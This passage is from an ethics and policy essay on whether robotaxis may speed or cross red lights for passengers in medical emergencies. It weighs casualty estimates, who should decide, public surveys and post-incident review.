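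Suppose one operator's cars never break a traffic rule for a passenger, while another's may speed modestly and creep across empty junctions once an emergency dispatcher confirms that the passenger is in danger.

The main argument for the second policy is that under strict compliance, some people die who could have lived. The number is small. If all of the roughly 1,900 emergencies a year assumed earlier for Waymo's Californian cars were confirmed heart attacks, and the cars drove every patient to hospital, speeding would save about one life every two years. If they were all reports of chest pain, and one in 20 was a heart attack, speeding would save one life every 38 to 66 years, depending on how much crash risk it adds. Many of these passengers should wait for an ambulance instead, which lowers the benefit further.

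Supporters of exceptions can reply that the benefit will grow with the fleet and that some patients gain much more than the average. Saving two minutes for someone in shock from a heart attack has about 20 times the usual benefit, according to the earlier estimates. Supporters can also argue that even a few deaths are worth preventing if the exception would cause fewer.

The risk of letting cars cross on red depends on the software working properly, and a large fleet is a reason against exceptions because one fault can affect many rides. Suppose a faulty update made 1% of Waymo's Californian rides cross one busy junction on red, and engineers took a week to notice. At the earlier estimate of 5 deaths per 100,000 crossings, which assumes someone is always approaching, the fault would cause 0.18 expected deaths. Crossing on red would take eight months to save that many people, even if all 1,900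 passengers a year had confirmed heart attacks.

Engineers could reduce this danger by keeping the exception locked until a dispatcher issues a code. The code would work for one car and one trip, and expire when the car reached the hospital. A fault could still make a car cross badly, but it could not easily make thousands do so. The dispatcher's check would also catch most false claims of illness.

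Strict compliance can also fail across a whole fleet. If a traffic light gets stuck on red, every car that obeys it literally will stop there. A participant in a British workshop on self-driving buses raised this case after saying that the bus should not break the law.

The concern about predictability is harder to answer, since other road users cannot tell that a particular robotaxi has a dispatcher's permission. One reply is that human drivers constantly bend rules, so a car that never does can itself be surprising. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, cite three ways to reconcile the two kinds of driver: automated cars could learn to interpret and even bend rules, humans could stay involved in the driving, or technology could force humans to drive like machines. They favour the first and propose that cars acquire "driving phronesis",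 from Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which means making decisions that suit the situation and draw on experience.

Practical wisdom would help a car merge into heavy traffic or understand a driver who flashes her headlights to let it in. It would help less in a medical emergency, because a car would meet too few of them to learn much. Driving slightly over the limit is common, but other drivers don't expect an ordinary-looking car to cross on red. Predictability is therefore a stronger argument against crossing red lights than against modest speeding on a clear road.

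The last argument for exceptions is parity. The driver of an ordinary taxi may decide to hurry for a sick passenger and may later convince a court that it was necessary. It seems unfair for a passenger to lose this chance because he booked a robotaxi.

D'Amato and colleagues have a good reply to this. Lawmakers can't be sure that humans will follow a new traffic rule, but if automated cars comply strictly, a change in the law changes how they drive. That gives the public more control over the roads than it has ever had. But lawmakers would have the same control over an exception. If a legislature allowed robotaxis to cross an empty junction at walking pace with a dispatcher's approval, the cars would do exactly that, whereas human drivers would go beyond what was allowed. The argument is therefore strongest against exceptions that companies write for themselves. Since waiting for a legislature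 or regulator leads to few deaths at present, an operator should ask for permission before it programs any car to cross on red.

### Who could decide

**The manufacturer or operator** knows the most about what its cars can detect and how quickly they can stop. Any good policy needs that information, but technical knowledge does not give a company authority over pedestrians. The company also has an interest in the result, because its customers are the passengers, not the people outside the car. Himmelreich argues that companies should democratise decisions that affect basic goods such as safety and liberty, through government regulation, the participation of those affected, or public deliberation.

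**The passenger** could decide, using a setting in the car. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose a control that lets passengers choose between moral approaches for accidents in which some harm is unavoidable. The manufacturer would have to make sure that the car carried out the passenger's choice. This arrangement respects people who disagree about ethics and makes clear who made the decision. Himmelreich also favours letting passengers set at least some driving parameters.

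This kind of control suits choices that mostly affect the person making them, such as which hospital to go to or whether to accept a slower, smoother ride. It is a poor way to decide how fast to drive in an emergency, because the passenger gets the benefit and strangers bear much of the risk. A frightened man with chest pain would choose the fastest setting, and few people would blame him. The control is also no use when the passenger is unconscious.

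**Remote supervisors** can talk to the passenger and see the junction, so they know things about the case that no legislator could. But they may have only seconds to act, they work for the operator, and two of them could treat identical patients differently. They are therefore better placed to apply a policy than to make one, for example by confirming that the conditions for an exception are met, or by refusing it because they can see children near the crossing.

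**The legislature** can bind every company, must debate in public, and answers to pedestrians as well as passengers. It is also slow, and its general rules will miss some cases, as Hart pointed out. It can partly address this by setting the priorities and letting a regulator adjust details such as the maximum speed for crossing a junction. But elected bodies can neglect minorities, such as the small share of voters who live near a hospital.

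In **public deliberation**, a group of ordinary people receives evidence and discusses it. They can learn why saving two minutes matters less than it sounds, which is hard to explain in a survey. But a few dozen people have no authority to bind everyone else, so their conclusions are best used as advice to a legislature or regulator.

In arguing for political philosophy, Himmelreich explains why it matters who decides, even when everyone agrees on the answer. Moral philosophy is mostly about what an individual should do, but people decide traffic policy together. He says such decisions must respect that people often disagree for good reasons, that they should keep some control over their own lives, and that only some institutions have the authority to impose a rule. Even if everyone thought eating meat was wrong, he argues, a private company might still have no right to regulate it. Similarly,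 an operator could work out the best policy on red lights and still lack the authority to impose that policy's risks on a town.

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, agree that the question is political but think Himmelreich does not separate politics from ethics clearly enough. Their view, political minimalism, is that morality begins when a person asks what to do about other people's interests, and politics begins when a community asks what to do about its shared ends and the means it has. For example, a passenger who is late for a meeting faces a moral question if he could pay to override a safety feature, but whether the law should let passengers do that is a political question.

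Under political minimalism, each community chooses and ranks its own ultimate ends, and its politics are good if they promote those ends successfully. Some other theories make one value, such as order or justice, the test of good politics. Letting communities choose suits traffic policy, since a dense city and a rural county could reasonably rank speed and quiet differently. It also allows them to set policy before philosophers agree.

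The weakness is that a community might rank its goals unfairly. If most residents use robotaxis and care little about the few who can't afford them, a policy that puts all the risk on those few could count as successful. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues allow freedom and equality to serve as political values only if the community invokes them. A pedestrian who is outvoted could still make the moral complaint that the policy wrongs her. Even if politics can settle who decides, those people still owe her a reason she could accept.

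### What people say they want

The best-known attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that showed people crashes in which a self-driving car had to kill one group or another. According to Gibea and Uszkai, it collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Participants' main preferences were to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The results fell into three broad cultural groups, Western, Eastern and Southern.

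Critics object to the game-like format, in which every choice has two options and certain deaths. D'Amato and colleagues add that American participants preferred the victims to be elderly, obese or people with criminal records, which shows how easily prejudice can enter the results. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) defends such experiments, crediting the Moral Machine with starting a public debate before the technology was widespread and thereby helping to inform policy. Both points can be true, since a survey can prompt useful debate even if it is a poor way to settle the question.

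The choices in a medical emergency are closer to those in *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed people in Britain about a self-driving bus in a city. Participants were recruited mostly through Facebook and rated each statement from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). The analysis covered 1,502 responses.

| Statement, shortened | Average rating |
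|---|---|
| The bus must share its data with government investigators after a crash | 8.94 |
| It should not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| It should break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| It should swerve or brake for a pedestrian even if passengers may be hurt | 6.96 |
| In an unavoidable collision, it should protect its passengers first | 5.23 |
| It may take more risks to make up time after a traffic jam | 3.39 |

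These people supported breaking a rule to prevent an injury but not to save time. For the man with chest pain, saving time might prevent a death, so the results could support either policy. Quoting only the 3.39 or only the 7.32 will make the public seem much more certain than it is.

Reed and colleagues also held two workshops in London, with 15 people in all. Several participants said the bus must always obey the rules of the road. Most opposed letting it move into a crossing on red to make way for an ambulance, whereas survey respondents had tended to favour breaking rules in such cases. One person said it should depend on the risk to those in the ambulance compared with the risk to those on the bus. When the participants ranked eight considerations, the safety of other road users came first on average, followed by trust, legality and the safety of passengers, with cost last.

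Fifteen volunteers can't represent Britain, and the difference may come from how the researchers presented the scenarios. The workshops were more useful for showing people's reasons. One participant put other road users first because they had not chosen the risk, which is close to Hansson's argument about consent. Another wanted a legal framework "set by society and not by the manufacturers". Some participants mentioned Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a reason to distrust car companies.

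#### Ordinary traffic instead of fatal dilemmas

Veljko Dubljević's research group studies less dramatic cases. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) tested how much people's judgements depend on the driver's character, on whether the driver obeys the rules, and on the outcome. In one story, a mother who is either caring or abusive is rushing her child to school. She either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor crash. In the other, a man is driving a cat to a veterinary hospital.

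The researchers gave these stories to 457 professional ethicists, about half as text and half as animated video. The ethicists rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

| Format | Driver obeyed the rule | Driver broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.79 | 5.17 |
| Video | 4.94 | 3.28 |

Ethicists who read the stories preferred the drivers who broke the rule, while those who watched the stories preferred the drivers who obeyed it. Cecchini and colleagues did not expect this and have no firm explanation. Readers may have treated the violations as trivial, or imagined circumstances that excused them. An earlier study with the same texts and a similar sample had not found the reversal, so the result may not be stable. But if changing the format can reverse experts' judgments, a regulator should not base a rule on one survey.

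The driver's character had the largest effect, with average ratings of 5.49 for good characters and 3.10 for bad ones. Character also had the largest effect in a second experiment, in which 146 students watched scenes on a 360-degree screen, including one of a man driving his pregnant wife to hospital. The students rated drivers who obeyed the rules less than one point higher than drivers who broke them, while the gap between good and bad characters was about three points.

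All the drivers were human, which limits what the study can show about robotaxis. People may approve of a father who speeds to hospital largely because he is loving. A robotaxi has no such character, so people may not approve of the same manoeuvre from it. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's driving style, such as gentle braking and courtesy at junctions, could influence approval in a similar way. Driving like this might make a car more popular, but it would not reduce the danger of crossing on red.

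The ethicists' judgements did not depend significantly on whether they favoured rules, consequences or virtue. This offers some hope of finding policies that people with different ethical theories can accept, though the researchers warn that the agreement might not hold when lives are at stake.

#### Finding out which considerations matter

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, developed a way to find out what a car's software should take into account. The team, which includes researchers from the Dutch organisation TNO, wants to build an ethical goal function, a weighted sum of considerations that society could inspect and update. They began with a list of considerations adapted from medical ethics and asked 100 people on a university campus, all aged 18 to 34, to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each one was in various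 traffic scenarios.

Physical harm scored 4.61 in critical scenarios, where serious harm was likely, and 3.91 in ordinary ones. Legality scored higher in ordinary scenarios (3.07) than in critical ones (2.42). Arrival time scored low in both, at 1.99 in critical scenarios and 2.37 in ordinary ones. Participants, who could add to the list, proposed damage to the surroundings and energy efficiency, neither of which comes up in medical ethics.

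Gros and colleagues conclude that the weights may need to change with the situation. That would be difficult in the case of the sick passenger, because the situation is critical inside the car but ordinary on the road around it, so it is unclear which weights should apply. Arrival time, the reason for hurrying, would also count for little unless the software treated the delay as physical harm to the passenger.

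Where several scenarios tested the same consideration, Gros and colleagues kept its highest score, because they wanted to know whether it was ever relevant. The scores are therefore not weights, and 4.61 for harm against 2.42 for the law does not mean that harm matters about twice as much. The researchers also say that their sample may be biased and that the legislator should decide which considerations to include.

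### What public opinion can justify

In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair about how far public opinion should guide the regulation of self-driving cars. Paulo and Kirchmair think morality is neither simply what most people believe nor something philosophers can discover on their own. Hölzer largely agrees but thinks engineers are missing from the discussion. A principle is of little use to a regulator if no car can detect the facts it depends on. He recommends that cars brake in a crash instead of swerving.

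Engineers should have a say in the hospital case too. A car can't measure whether a passenger is really dying. It can only check whether a dispatcher has confirmed an emergency. The public might approve of crossing on red for a dying passenger, but they may feel differently about the rule once they learn that most confirmed emergencies will turn out to be less serious.

Gibea and Uszkai describe a three-step procedure that gives opinion a sensible role. Researchers collect people's moral intuitions, test which are reliable, and leave the remaining conflicts to political deliberation. The second step would remove a preference for killing people with criminal records, however many participants shared it. It would also mark ethicists' preference for rule-breaking as unreliable, since it appeared among those who read the stories but disappeared in the video.

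Surveys can therefore show that a policy has little support, reveal a consideration that experts missed, or test whether people understand the reasons for a rule. They can't determine how much risk to a pedestrian is justified to save a passenger a given number of minutes. A majority's approval also can't invalidate the objection of someone who bears the danger and gets nothing in return.

### Records and review after a violation

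An operator that breaks a traffic rule to help a passenger should expect to explain why. Reed and colleagues note that software trained on examples cannot explain or justify its own decisions, which is a problem for an injured person who has to prove that somebody was negligent. The car and the operator therefore need to store the evidence as events happen. A useful record would include

- what the passenger said and what the dispatcher concluded,
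- how far away the nearest ambulance was, and which lawful options the operator considered,
- who approved the violation, and under which version of the policy,
- what the sensors detected at the junction, and how close anyone came, and
- how much time the violation saved, and what doctors found at the hospital.

The last item matters because the drive record alone can't show whether the emergency was real. Doctors' findings are private, so the operator would need the patient's consent or a law that lets reviewers see the findings without sharing them with the company.

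Operators should also keep records of emergencies in which the car waited rather than break a traffic rule. If reviewers see only the violations, they will learn about pedestrians frightened by a hurrying car but not about patients who got worse at a red light. That would push them towards strict compliance whether or not it was the better policy.

Different people need different explanations. The passenger or his family should be able to learn why the car did or did not hurry. A pedestrian who had to jump back from the crossing has at least as strong a claim to an explanation, but she may not know there was an emergency, so the operator needs an easy way for her to report what happened and get an answer. She does not need the passenger's name or diagnosis. The police and the regulator need the full record, and the public needs regular totals.

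The survey by Reed and colleagues suggests that people would support this. Responses on sharing data with government investigators after a crash were among the most consistent, with 64.4% of participants agreeing completely. In the workshops, people accepted sharing data for safety, but not selling it or using it for marketing, and some wanted images of faces kept private.

The participants disagreed about who should investigate. One wanted an independent body to examine every collision, even if nobody was hurt, because operators and manufacturers have an interest in the result. Another thought the company should settle the matter with the other party, as drivers do when they exchange details after a crash. Settling privately is reasonable for a scratched door but doesn't work for a deliberate violation, because the people it endangered may never find out and the same policy will endanger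 others the next day.

An independent reviewer should therefore look at every deliberate violation at first, and at a sample once there are many. Deaths will be too rare to guide the review. If 1,900 trips a year each included one careful crossing, the earlier estimate of 0.25 deaths per 100,000 crossings would mean one death every 210 years or so, on average. Even at 20 times that risk, there would be only about one death every ten years. Reviewers would learn much sooner from near misses, such as a cyclist detected only after the car had begun to cross.

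They could also check the most important assumption, which is how many of the emergencies are real. By the earlier estimate, crossing an empty junction for suspected heart attacks is worthwhile only if at least 2% of them are real. After 400 trips, a rate of 5% would mean about 20 real heart attacks and a rate of 2% about 8, a noticeable difference. A legislature could make the exception expire after two years unless the reviewer's published figures justified renewing it.
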